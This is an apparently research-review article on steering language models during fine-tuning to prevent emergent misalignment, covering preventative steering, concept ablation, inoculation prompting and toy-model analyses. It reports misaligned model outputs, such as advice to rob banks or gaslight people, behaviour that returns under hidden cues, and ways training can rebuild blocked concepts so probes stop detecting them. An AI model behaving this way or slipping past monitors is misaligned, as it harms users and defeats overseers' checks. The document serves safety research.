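# Training-time activation steering and unintended generalisation in language models

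## What it means to steer a model during training

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes internally, without changing its prompt. Researchers developed the technique for models that had already been trained, altering these numbers while the model answers. Since 2025, several groups have also used it during training. Their training data usually mix something useful with something unwanted, and they steer the model so that it learns only the useful part. They then run the trained model without steering.

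Removing the steering after training raises doubts, because training adapts a model to the conditions it is trained under, and the model then runs under different ones. Whether training can undo or bypass the steering, and what else changes in the process, depends on how these models compute and learn.

### Activations, layers and steering vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, it computes a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation, and the running total that the layers keep changing is called the residual stream. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of language models, each layer takes a linear projection of the residual stream as its input, computes something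 from it, and adds a linear projection of the result back to the stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, anything a researcher inserts at one layer stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, worked with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. Each activation is therefore a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. The further an activation lies along one of these directions, the more the concept shows up in the output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes personality traits in these terms. Probes rely on the same correspondence. A probe is a small classifier that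 estimates from activations whether a concept, such as deception, is present, and developers can run one as a monitor while a model works.

To steer, one first needs the direction. The standard recipe compares two sets of answers. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, followed it for the trait "evil". They put the same questions to a model twice, once under a system prompt that begins "You are an evil assistant" and once under "You are a helpful assistant". A second model scored every answer for evilness from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept a pair only if the first answer scored at least 50 and the second scored less. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the evil answers, did the same for the others, and subtracted:

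*v* = (mean activation on trait answers) − (mean activation on anti-trait answers)

The result *v* is a steering vector. Subtraction largely cancels what the two sets have in common, such as grammar and subject matter, and leaves mostly the trait. But if evil answers also tend to be blunter or shorter, the vector will contain some bluntness and brevity too. The method also depends on the model showing the trait on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with traits such as hate speech, which safety-trained models refuse to produce. The usual filter rejected every pair of answers, so the researchers used the pairs with the largest gap in scores instead.

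Steering itself is one addition:

*h′* = *h* + *εv*

Here *h* is the original activation, *h′* is the steered one, and *ε* is the steering strength. A positive *ε* makes the trait more likely, and a negative *ε* makes it less likely. The size of *ε* means little by itself because *ε* multiplies a vector whose length varies with the trait, layer and model.

Steering a finished model in this way, with its weights fixed, is called inference-time steering. For example, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a direction in GPT-4o that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from models that had become malicious made them behave better. This is evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying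 it. However, at strengths high enough to produce the effect, some answers became incoherent or broke off.

### Fine-tuning and the problem of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. At each position in an example the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that really follows. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight in the model, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step downhill,

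*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*,

where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the step size, and repeats this for batch after batch of examples. Many researchers leave the original weights alone and train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra matrices attached to the layers.

To compute the gradient, the software runs the example forward through the layers and then works backwards from the loss, obtaining a gradient for each activation as well as for each weight. The negative of the activation gradient, −∂*L*/∂*h*, is the direction in which a small change to the activation would lower the loss. Training can change an activation only by changing the weights that produce it, which is a large part of why steering during training is hard to predict.

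Fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour in ways that its training examples don't show. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour after training on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI reproduced it by training a model on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked that model for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect from the better-known weakening of refusals, in which a model complies with harmful requests it would previously have declined. An emergently misaligned model suggests harmful things to people who didn't ask for them.

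How often a model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports that Betley's group found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Researchers disagree about why training on narrow data generalises so widely. Nadaf distinguishes two families of explanation. In the first, bad examples change the model's estimate of what sort of author would write them, and because the model relies on that estimate everywhere, its behaviour changes everywhere. In the second, the broad change is a by-product of optimisation, because some weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the question as open because the evidence for each explanation comes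 from a different mix of models, data and training set-ups.

If much of the unwanted generalisation depends on a direction in the model's activations that researchers can find, they can act on that direction during training and leave the data unchanged. Developers could repair the data instead, but they would first have to notice the problem, and they could not do so before release if the model behaved well in every test. They can also steer the finished model, but they then have to intervene in every answer, each time risking incoherence.

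### Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the evil vector to a model's activations during training to stop the model from becoming evil.

Grant and colleagues, for example, steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while training it on 4,681 examples of malicious answers. In one, a user wants to help someone become open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolating the person. Before training, the researchers computed the evil vector, *v*, from the model and kept it fixed. For each batch of examples, they ran the text through the model and added 2*v* to the output of layer 20 of 28 at every token position. They then measured the loss on the steered output, computed the gradient, and updated the adapter. After three passes through the data, they removed the vector and tested the model.

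The rationale for steering during training is that it leaves the weights less to learn. In a simplified example with a single number, suppose the loss on the evil examples is lowest when the activation's component along the evil direction equals 3, and the untouched model produces 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 3. If a steering vector supplies 2, the weights need to produce only 1, so the component falls to 1 when the vector is removed. Riché and colleagues similarly describe the vector as a constant dose that relieves the optimiser of pressure to move the weights in that direction.

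A simplified picture of training with one dimension and a single target value is at best partly true, since real training has thousands of dimensions and no such target. Grant and colleagues found that the vector can raise the loss at strengths where it protects well, which would be unexpected if it simply replaced the change the weights would otherwise learn.

### Concept ablation takes the concept away

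Concept ablation goes the opposite way. It deletes from the activations whatever lies along the direction of the unwanted concept, so that training has to fit the data without it. For a single direction *u* of length 1, the operation is *h′* = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*. For several directions at once, collected as the columns of a matrix *Q* (each of length 1 and at right angles to the others), it is

*h′* = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*.

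A two-dimensional example shows how ablation differs from addition. Let *h* = (2, 3), and let the unwanted concept lie along the first axis. Adding twice the vector (1, 0) gives (4, 3). Ablation gives (0, 3), whatever the first number is.

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, set out the method in three stages. They first look for directions, for instance by fine-tuning the model in the ordinary way, recording how its activations differ from before, and extracting the directions along which the difference varies most. People, or another language model, then inspect the passages of text that score highest on each direction and pick out those that seem to represent the unwanted concept, such as violence or illegal activity. Next comes the real fine-tuning, in which the software projects these directions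 out at every step. At the end the researchers switch the projection off and use the model normally. In their main test, models trained this way still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers.

The projection affects learning on both the forward and backward passes. On the forward pass, it removes the concept from the activations that later layers receive. On the backward pass, it removes the gradient's component along the blocked directions, so earlier layers get no signal to produce more or less of the concept at that point. By contrast, adding a fixed vector doesn't block any of the gradient, and changes it only because the model now makes different errors.

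A reader of the post by kh4dien and colleagues found it odd that adding a concept and removing it should have similar results. Both methods aim to discourage the model from learning to rely on the unwanted direction. Preventative steering adds the direction during training so that the model has less reason to learn it, while concept ablation projects it out to block its use. The methods probably fail in different ways, since an added vector can be too strong or too weak, and a projection can miss part of the concept.

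### The same idea with a prompt

Inoculation prompting is a counterpart to training-time activation steering that needs no access to the model's internals. The developer asks for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training and drops the request afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with mathematics questions whose answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these learns both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out in testing, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. Using the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the same way, they nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets.

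Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, explain that training puts less pressure on the model to change if it already shows the behaviour because the prompt requests it. Their evidence is a noisy correlation between how strongly a prompt brings out the behaviour before training and how well that prompt protects against learning it. They regard preventative steering as a variant of their method that changes activations instead of prompts.

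The prompt version matters here because it has been tested more and has been used in production training by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). However, evidence about prompts is only indirect evidence about vectors, because a prompt alters activations at every layer in ways that depend on the text, whereas a steering vector shifts them the same way every time.

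### Four ways to fail

All three methods optimise the weights with the intervention present and then use them without it. Training looks for weights *θ* that minimise *L*(*θ*, *ε*) at some strength *ε* above zero, and the developer deploys those weights at *ε* = 0. The training loss does not measure the model's behaviour at *ε* = 0, so good behaviour there depends on generalisation, which can fail in at least four ways that call for different tests.

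The weights may learn the trait despite the intervention. kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that the directions their own method removes may be "leaky", capturing only part of the concept, and that training may then build the behaviour from what is left. People often say in such cases that the model "routes around" the intervention, a phrase that describes gradient descent and implies no intention. Each update changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss from where they currently stand. If the intervention closes one path to a lower loss and another is open, the updates accumulate along the open one. The model need not represent the intervention at all for this to happen.

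Steering a model during training may also change behaviours it was not meant to affect, including ones the developer wanted. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning to write in capitals, and Wichers and colleagues sometimes saw models become more compliant with harmful requests. Riché and colleagues point out that setting the learning rate to zero would prevent emergent misalignment perfectly, since the model would learn nothing. A low rate of the unwanted trait is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how well the model learned what it was supposed to learn.

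The behaviour may return under some cue. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they found it after inoculation prompting and after simpler remedies such as diluting bad data with good. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, as if they were code, 25% were misaligned. After inoculation prompting, even prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt but had the opposite meaning could trigger the behaviour. With steering, the most obvious cue is the vector itself, which no user can type. But a prompt that happens to push activations the same way might in principle trigger the behaviour even after the vector is removed.

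The developer's monitors may stop working, because a probe is fitted to a particular model's activations and training changes them. If a developer blocks the direction for deception and the concept returns along another one, a probe aimed at the old direction will miss it. A direction good enough for monitoring is also a natural one to steer against in training. OpenAI, for example, proposed its misaligned-persona direction as the basis of an early warning system. A developer who uses the same direction for both purposes could end up with a model that looks clean on the monitor whether or not its behaviour has improved.

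## Why training might cancel or get around a steering intervention

Gradient descent fits the weights to the conditions of training, including any steering vector. How much and in what way the weights adjust to the vector depends on the data, the vector's strength and what other changes could lower the loss. These dependencies are easy to follow in models with only a few parameters, although real networks break several of those models' assumptions.

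### Compensation and overshoot

Suppose a single number describes how strongly a model shows a trait. The weights contribute *b*, which starts at 0, the steering vector contributes *ε*, and the training data call for a total of *t*. A simple loss for this model is

*L* = ½(*b* + *ε* − *t*)².

Its gradient with respect to *b* is *b* + *ε* − *t*, so gradient descent lowers *b* when the total is too high and raises it when the total is too low. Training ends when the total equals *t*, which happens at

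*b* = *t* − *ε*.

Once the developer removes the vector, only *b* is left.

| Level the data call for (*t*) | Steering strength (*ε*) | Loss before training | Trait level after removal (*b*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

With no steering, the model learns the trait in full. At a strength of 1, the vector alone matches the training data, so the loss is already zero and the weights don't change. At a strength of 2, the total starts one unit too high. With a step size of 0.5, the first three updates take *b* to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, on the way to −1. Because the weights have compensated for the vector, removing it leaves the model with less of the trait than it had before training, which is called overshoot.

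Overshoot also occurs in the last row, where the data are harmless and call for none of the trait. This matters in practice because few training sets are uniformly bad. Suppose half the examples call for 1, half call for 0, and *b* has to be the same for all of them. The average loss is then lowest at *b* = 0.5 − *ε*. A strength of 1 would be ideal for the bad half alone, but here it gives *b* = −0.5. If the weights can distinguish the two kinds of example, *b* can settle at 0 on prompts like those in the bad half and at −1 on prompts like those in the harmless half. Ordinary users' prompts are probably more like the harmless ones.

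The end point doesn't depend on the starting point. A model that already has the trait, at *b* = 1, also finishes at −1 when *t* is 1 and *ε* is 2, whereas ordinary training on the same data would leave it at 1. The toy model therefore predicts that strong steering can remove an existing trait even while a language model trains on examples of it.

One part of this picture carries over to real networks exactly. In the toy model, the loss changes with *ε* at the same rate as it changes with *b*. Grant and colleagues derive the counterpart for a vector *v* that the software adds at every token position:

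d*L*/d*ε* = Σ ∇*L*·*v*,

where ∇*L* is the gradient with respect to the activation at one position, and the sum runs over all positions. If the loss first falls as the strength increases and then rises, the turning point is where the summed gradient along *v* changes sign. Beyond that strength, the steered activations lie further along *v* than would fit the data best, so the gradient now favours less of the trait, as Grant and colleagues' measurements on Qwen2.5-7B bear out. The equation describes the pressure at one moment and along one direction, however, and doesn't determine where the weights end up.

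The toy model also leaves out many other things. Developers usually stop training after a few passes through the data, perhaps long before compensation is complete. A negative trait level can also be hard to observe, because a model that gives no evil answers at *b* = 0 cannot give fewer at *b* = −1. Overshoot might then appear only in other forms, such as needless refusals.

The weights may also be unable to produce the exact opposite of the vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares steering and fine-tuning on a layer that receives *x* and outputs *x* + *F*(*x*). Steering the output acts on the whole sum, while fine-tuning the layer changes only *F*, so the two can express different functions. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a weight matrix cannot absorb a constant offset, because its output depends on its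 input. By the same reasoning, a LoRA adapter made only of matrices can't subtract a constant vector exactly. It could come close if the activations share a large component, since a matrix can turn that component into a nearly constant output. Compensation in a real model is therefore likely to be approximate and to vary from prompt to prompt.

Overshoot should shrink if the strength of the intervention can also change during training. Suppose *ε* starts at 2, the total that best fits the data is 1, and *ε* adjusts 30 times as fast as *b*. The total has to fall by 1, and *b* contributes only 1/31 of that, ending at about −0.03. Riché and colleagues did something similar with adapters instead of vectors. They trained one adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then froze it and kept it attached while a second adapter learned the task. In two of their three variants, trainable gates could weaken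 the frozen adapter, and in one of these the gates had 30 times the learning rate of the task adapter. Across nine set-ups, the gated variants kept more of the wanted trait than the ungated one but suppressed the unwanted trait less. This is consistent with reduced overshoot, but the confidence intervals are wide and the researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Training never tests the model without the vector

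In the toy model, removing the vector can have only one effect, because the two contributions simply add. The later layers of a real network can also learn to respond more or less strongly to the vector. To allow for this, let a second adjustable number, *c*, scale the response, so that the total becomes *b* + (1 + *c*)*ε*. Every training example comes with the same *ε*, and the data constrain nothing but the total. With *t* = 1 and *ε* = 2, each of the following fits perfectly:

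- *b* = −1 and *c* = 0. The model responds to the vector as before, and the weights offset the excess.
- *b* = 0 and *c* = −0.5. The later layers discount the vector by half, and the weights contribute nothing of their own.
- *b* = 1 and *c* = −1. The later layers disregard the vector, and the weights have learned the whole trait.

The training loss is zero in all three cases, but when the developer removes the vector, the trait level is −1, 0 or 1. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these cases, because no example shows how the model should behave without the vector, which is the behaviour the developer cares about.

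The outcome depends on how gradient descent moves from its starting point. In this toy model, the gradient for *c* is always *ε* times the gradient for *b*, so the two change in a fixed proportion. Starting from zero, with equal step sizes, they end at *b* = −0.2 and *c* = −0.4, and the overshoot is a fifth of what it was without *c*. With a weak vector of strength 0.5, training ends at *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, and the model shows the trait at level 1 with the vector and at 0.4 without it. The gap of 0.6 is larger than the 0.5 that the vector originally supplied, because the model has learned to respond more strongly to the vector, making some of the trait conditional on the vector being present.

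For harmless data steered at a strength of 1, the same calculation gives *b* = −0.5 and *c* = −0.5. Half of the adjustment is a lasting push away from the trait, and half is a weaker response to the vector. A commenter on the post announcing Tan and colleagues' paper described much the same split for inoculation prompting. If a prompt asks for bad behaviour and the training example shows good behaviour, training pushes the model partly to behave well in general and partly to ignore such prompts, or all prompts. One of the companion paper's authors then tested this on clean data and reported that inoculation weakened instruction-following on Reddit data but not on coding problems.

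A developer might hope to settle the question by leaving the vector out of some batches. If those batches contain bad examples, fitting them requires *b* = 1, which teaches the trait directly. If they contain only harmless examples, *b* stays at 0, and the weights have to fit the bad examples in the other batches by changing *c*. The model then behaves well by default, but the trait is tied even more closely to the vector. In the same discussion, a member of Tan and colleagues' team proposed the equivalent for prompts, pairing malicious prompts with malicious answers and benign prompts with benign ones, and expected the malicious behaviour to appear only with the malicious prompts. The approach requires someone to sort the good examples from the bad, at least roughly.

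Conditional behaviour of this kind is well documented for prompts. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), call a trait "conditionalized" on a pattern if the trained model shows it much more strongly with that pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it. They trained models to answer playfully and in French, with the same prompt in every example. Even training with a prompt unrelated to either trait suppressed one or both when the prompt was left out at test time. Some of what looks like inoculation may therefore come from the change of context between training and testing. The effect is erratic, however. When the traits were Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made both generalise better. Most of these results also rest on a single training run. Replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings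 usually brought the wanted trait back, but in most set-ups the unwanted one came back too. Tan and colleagues themselves suggest that inoculated models may learn to show a trait only when some trigger is present.

Experiments with vectors, however, suggest that they do not protect a model merely by serving as a cue. If they did, an irrelevant vector should work almost as well. In the toy model, a vector that has no effect on the trait at first, but to which the weights can learn to respond, would cut the learned trait from 1 to 0.2 at a strength of 2. Grant and colleagues tested a random vector of the same length as the evil one, and the model still acquired 98% as much of the trait as it did with no defence. With a sycophancy vector, it acquired 95% as much. Their models evidently learned very little through a new response to an arbitrary vector, which suggests that *c* changes much less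 readily than *b*. Later layers already respond to the evil vector, though, so training may adjust that response more easily than it could create a new one.

Grant and colleagues also found that most of the defended model's remaining evil behaviour disappeared when they tested it under a different system prompt from the one used in training. This effect had nothing to do with the vector, so a test under one unfamiliar prompt could make steering look more effective than it is.

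### Overlapping directions

So far we have assumed that the vector affects only one trait. In a real model, adding *εv* also changes the activation's component along any other unit vector *u* by *ε*(*v*·*u*), which is zero only if *u* and *v* are at right angles.

In a two-dimensional activation space, let *v* = (1, 0) be the evil direction and *u* = (0.6, 0.8) the direction for directness, which the developer wants the model to learn. Their inner product is 0.6. Suppose the training answers are both evil and direct, and fitting them requires a shift of (1, 0.5), whose inner product with each direction is 1. If the toy model's rule applies to each dimension separately, the weights end at (1, 0.5) − *εv*.

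At a strength of 1, the weights end at (0, 0.5). The model hasn't become evil, but its directness is only 0.4, compared with 1 after ordinary training. The vector supplied the other 0.6 during training, so the weights had less to learn. At a strength of 2, the weights end at (−1, 0.5) and directness falls to −0.2. The model is now less direct than it was before training on direct answers, and a developer who measured only evil would miss this.

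Ablation has the same problem. If an activation points along *u* with a reading of 1, removing its component along *v* leaves (0, 0.8), and the reading drops to 0.64.

A developer who knows about the overlap can subtract it from the vector. Subtracting 0.6*u* from *v* gives (0.64, −0.48), which has no component along directness. The new vector also has a smaller evil component, so the strength has to rise to about 1.56 to supply the same amount of evil. Training then ends at (0, 1.25), with no evil and full directness. However, the second number is now 1.25 instead of the 0.5 that fits the data, which disturbs any other concept that depends on that dimension. Protecting one concept can therefore shift the side effects to others that nobody thought to measure.

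How much concepts overlap in practice has to be measured. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions have an inner product of around 0.014, so a steering vector should hardly affect most unrelated concepts. Substantial overlap is more likely between traits that occur together in text or that the extraction method fails to separate.

Inner products are also a poor guide to which traits affect each other. Grant and colleagues found that a model trained on sycophantic answers scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy, and that adding the evil vector at a strength of 5 during training cut this to 59.2. The sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. An inner product is the same in both directions, so if overlap explained everything, two vectors of similar length should affect each other's traits about equally. The difference must come from how later layers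 use the two vectors or from what the two datasets train the model to do, and comparing directions at one layer doesn't measure either.

### How training rebuilds a blocked concept

When ablation blocks a concept that would help the model fit the data, training can still lower the loss by encoding that concept differently. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), by Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, works out what happens next.

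They start with a two-layer linear model. The first layer turns a wanted feature *x* and an unwanted feature *s* into an activation

*z* = *xp* + *sq*,

where *p* and *q* are the directions that encode the two features. A fixed projection *P* then removes the direction that encodes *s*, and an output layer *w* computes the prediction *w*·*Pz*. Before the projection came in, the model had trained until it used both features.

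Let *δ* be the prediction minus the correct answer. Their first proposition shows that a gradient step of size *η* changes the encoding of the unwanted feature by

Δ*q* = −*η* E(*δs*) *Pw*,

where E(*δs*) is the average of the error times *s*, a measure of how closely the model's mistakes track the unwanted feature. The change lies entirely along *Pw*, which has no component in the blocked direction. The old encoding therefore stays exactly as it was, while a new one grows along the direction that the output already uses to read the wanted feature.

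For example, let *p* = (1, 0), *q* = (0, 1) and *w* = (2, 1), so that the model predicts 2*x* + *s*, and suppose this matches the target exactly. The two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Projecting out the second dimension turns *w* into *Pw* = (2, 0), and the prediction becomes 2*x*. The error is then −*s*, so E(*δs*) = −1. With a step size of 0.05, the first update moves *q* from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1). The prediction now depends on *s* again, with a coefficient of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

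Fel and colleagues give the general formula for this first step,

Δ*β* = *η*‖*Pw*‖²*β*,

where *β* on the right is how much the best prediction depends on *s* (1 in this example) and Δ*β* is how much of that dependence returns. Here it gives 0.05 × 4 × 1 = 0.2, as before. A single update has restored a fifth of what the projection removed, and if *w* hardly changes, ten updates restore about 89%.

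Regrowth is this quick because both factors in the formula for Δ*q* start out large. *Pw* is large because the model needs it to read the wanted feature, and E(*δs*) is large because the prediction has just lost a useful input. The formula also doesn't require any of the new encoding to exist already. If the growth rate were proportional to the amount already rebuilt, regrowth after a clean removal would start very slowly.

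The equations also imply that switching the projection off after training would make the prediction depend on *s* twice as strongly as the data warrant, although Fel and colleagues keep it on. By the end of training, the new encoding alone supplies the full dependence on *s*, and switching the projection off reactivates the frozen old encoding as well. Concept ablation normally begins with a model that hasn't yet learned to use the concept for the task, so the old contribution should be small and switching the projection off should expose mainly the new one. A developer who ablates a trait that the model already has would be taking a greater risk.

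The second proposition extends the argument to networks with a residual stream *r*, to which each layer, or block, adds its output *fᵢ*. If the projection follows block *j*, gradient descent changes the weights *θᵢ* of any block up to that point in proportion to

−E[*δ* (∂*fᵢ*/∂*θᵢ*)ᵀ (∂*rⱼ*/∂*rᵢ*)ᵀ *P*∇*F*].

From right to left, the expression starts with ∇*F*, which describes how the output depends on the activation that the later layers receive. *P* removes the blocked part of this gradient. The next factor carries the remaining signal back from block *j* to block *i*, and the one after that converts it into changes to block *i*'s weights. Because every block adds to the residual stream, the signal also reaches each earlier block by a direct path that leaves it unchanged. Training therefore pushes all the blocks before the projection to rebuild the concept along directions that later layers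 use.

A deep network also offers more ways around a projection than the two-layer model does. Only the output weights of the block immediately before the projection are frozen along the blocked direction. Later blocks receive the filtered activation but add their results to the full stream, so they can write the concept back along the blocked direction. Attention might also bring the concept in from other token positions. To keep the direction empty, a developer would have to project it out at every later layer.

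In the numerical example, the new encoding of *s* lies along the first dimension, which also carries *x*. If a developer finds the new encoding and removes it as well, this also removes part of the wanted feature. Refitting the projection very frequently can also push the concept into a nonlinear form, which a linear probe misses but a nonlinear probe can still detect.

The theory assumes a sharply defined concept and a model that starts near its best possible loss, and Fel and colleagues' main test of it uses image classifiers. Glass and colleagues provide a rough parallel in language models. They edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to remove or weaken what those weights contribute along the refusal direction. The models' average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a general dataset in which about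 one example in a thousand was a refusal, and the rate rose to 61%. Yet across all their experiments, fine-tuning had reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, so the behaviour had returned by some means other than undoing the edit.

Unlike Fel and colleagues' projection, the edit did not block the gradient. Training could therefore have reversed it, but did not. Glass and colleagues think the models may have recovered through refusal circuits they already had, in which case training need not have built a new encoding. Recovery also depended on the training signal. After reinforcement learning on other data, where the pressure to refuse was much sparser, the models refused only 7% of harmful requests.

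### When gradient descent takes the intended path

Concept ablation sometimes works, which is puzzling if training can rebuild a blocked concept within a few updates. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on the method, offers an explanation in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent generally finds the easiest way to improve performance on the training data. If a model can do well only by breaking the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model could also do well by learning what the developer intended, the intervention has what Nanda calls "a much lower bar" to meet, because breaking it need only be harder than learning the intended behaviour.

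A steering intervention can make the intended route supply most of the fit without blocking every alternative, as a toy model with two routes to the same fit shows. Suppose each unit of weight change improves the fit by 2 along the unwanted route and by 1 along the intended route. Gradient descent moves the weights twice as far along the unwanted route, and each unit there counts double, so that route supplies 80% of the fit. Now suppose an intervention closes the unwanted route and leaves only a bypass, along which each unit of weight change improves the fit by 0.5. The bypass then supplies 20% of the fit and the intended route 80%.

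If the bypass is worth 2, however, it supplies 80% of the fit and the intervention has achieved nothing. Fel and colleagues' theory suggests that bypasses can be this good, because a rebuilt concept can use a strong direction to the output that already exists. If there is no intended route, the whole fit eventually comes through the bypass, and a weaker bypass only slows the process.

More exactly, the formula for Δ*q* implies that pressure to rebuild the concept is proportional to E(*δs*), the extent to which the model's remaining errors track the concept. Learning the intended solution removes this pressure if it eliminates those errors or leaves only errors unrelated to the concept. The pressure continues if the concept would explain some of the data that the intended solution does not.

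Insecure code probably meets this condition fairly well. A model can learn to write vulnerable programs without becoming malicious in general, and once it has, general malice would do little to improve its predictions further. Nanda cites concept ablation on such data as evidence that the argument "seems to somewhat work". The malicious conversations that Grant and colleagues used are different because the answers themselves are evil. To predict them well, a model has to learn the trait, at least for questions like those in the training set. An intervention on such data must either withstand the full pressure to learn the trait or supply the trait itself so that the pressure never arises.

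Preventative steering supplies the trait during training, but Nanda's argument gives no reason to think it will avoid overshoot, its characteristic failure. Weights that settle at *t* − *ε* fit the data while the vector is in place, without breaking the intervention, and this may well be the easiest path for training to take.

Many cases probably lie between insecure code and openly evil answers, with an intended solution that fits nearly as well as the unwanted one. Fel and colleagues analyse such a case by giving the wanted features a correlation of *ρ* with the unwanted one. After the projection removes the concept, the model can bring its loss back down by rebuilding the concept or by relying more on the wanted features, and at first it does both. The recovery has a fast phase and then a slow one, with rates in the ratio (1 + *ρ*) to (1 − *ρ*). During the slow phase, weight shifts back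 from the wanted features to the rebuilt concept.

When the wanted features have a correlation of 0.95 with the concept, the slow phase of training is 39 times slower than the fast one. If training stops when the model relies most on the wanted features, the model has recovered about 98% of the lost performance, while its reliance on the concept is only 53% of the original level. If the wanted features were unrelated to the concept, the same recovery would require 86% reliance. At a correlation of 0.5 the benefit nearly disappears, with reliance at about 62% compared with 67% for unrelated features. At any correlation below 1, training to convergence brings reliance back to 100%. The wanted features are easier to learn to use at first but never fit quite as well as the concept, so they protect the model only if training stops in time. Short fine-tuning runs are therefore safer than long ones,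 although real training curves rarely show where the fast phase ends.

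## What gradients and losses show when a trait vector is added

A model may score low on a trait after preventative steering because the vector supplied the trait during training and left the weights little to learn, or because the vector supplied too much of it and training pushed the model away from the trait. These cases should have different side effects, but the final score doesn't distinguish them. Grant and colleagues therefore measured gradients and losses with and without the evil vector, altered the gradient to see which parts of it mattered, and compared the vector with inoculation prompts throughout.

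### Matching a vector against a prompt

Any comparison between steering and inoculation prompting depends on their settings, because both methods can be made stronger or weaker. For steering, *ε* sets the strength. Inoculation prompting protects most when every training example carries the same prompt, and less when each example's prompt is drawn at random from a larger set. Grant and colleagues found that training on evil data produced an evil score of 1.7 with one prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten.

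They chose the settings by how much each defence interfered with a harmless habit, writing in capitals. They converted all the evil answers to capital letters, so that the models would learn malice and capitals together, and then measured the share of capitals in the trained models' answers. Without a defence, the share was 99.4%. Three was the smallest number of prompts that preserved at least half of this share (54.8%), and a steering strength of 2 came closest to the same figure (50.8%).

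On the original evil data, these settings cut the evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with prompts. The untrained model scores 0. Each figure is the average of 200 answers, which GPT-4.1-mini scored from 0 to 100. Individual scores varied widely, and 30% of the steered model's answers scored 50 or more. When asked how it handles conflicts between groups, the steered model sometimes gave harmless advice and sometimes recommended targeting the most vulnerable group first. When a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, rescored the answers, it didn't significantly reverse any of 5,005 comparisons, but it scored some of the partly defended models up to 32 points higher. The rankings are therefore much more reliable than the absolute scores.

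The next table gives the results at other settings when the training answers were in capitals. The evil scores and the capitalisation results come from separate sets of test questions.

| Defence during training | Evil score | Capital letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.2 | 99.4% |
| Vector, strength 1 | 61.1 | 97.2% |
| Vector, strength 2 | 32.5 | 50.8% |
| Vector, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
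| Vector, strength 6 | 4.3 | 3.2% |
| Vector, strength 9 | 1.4 | 9.0% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 99.5% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 54.8% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Whichever method was used, when protection was nearly complete, the model showed almost none of the harmless behaviour it was trained on, writing in capital letters. Overlapping directions don't obviously explain this large off-target change, since capital letters have little to do with malice. The model may have failed to learn to write in capitals, or it may have learned to do so only when the vector is present. A test without the vector can't distinguish between these two explanations.

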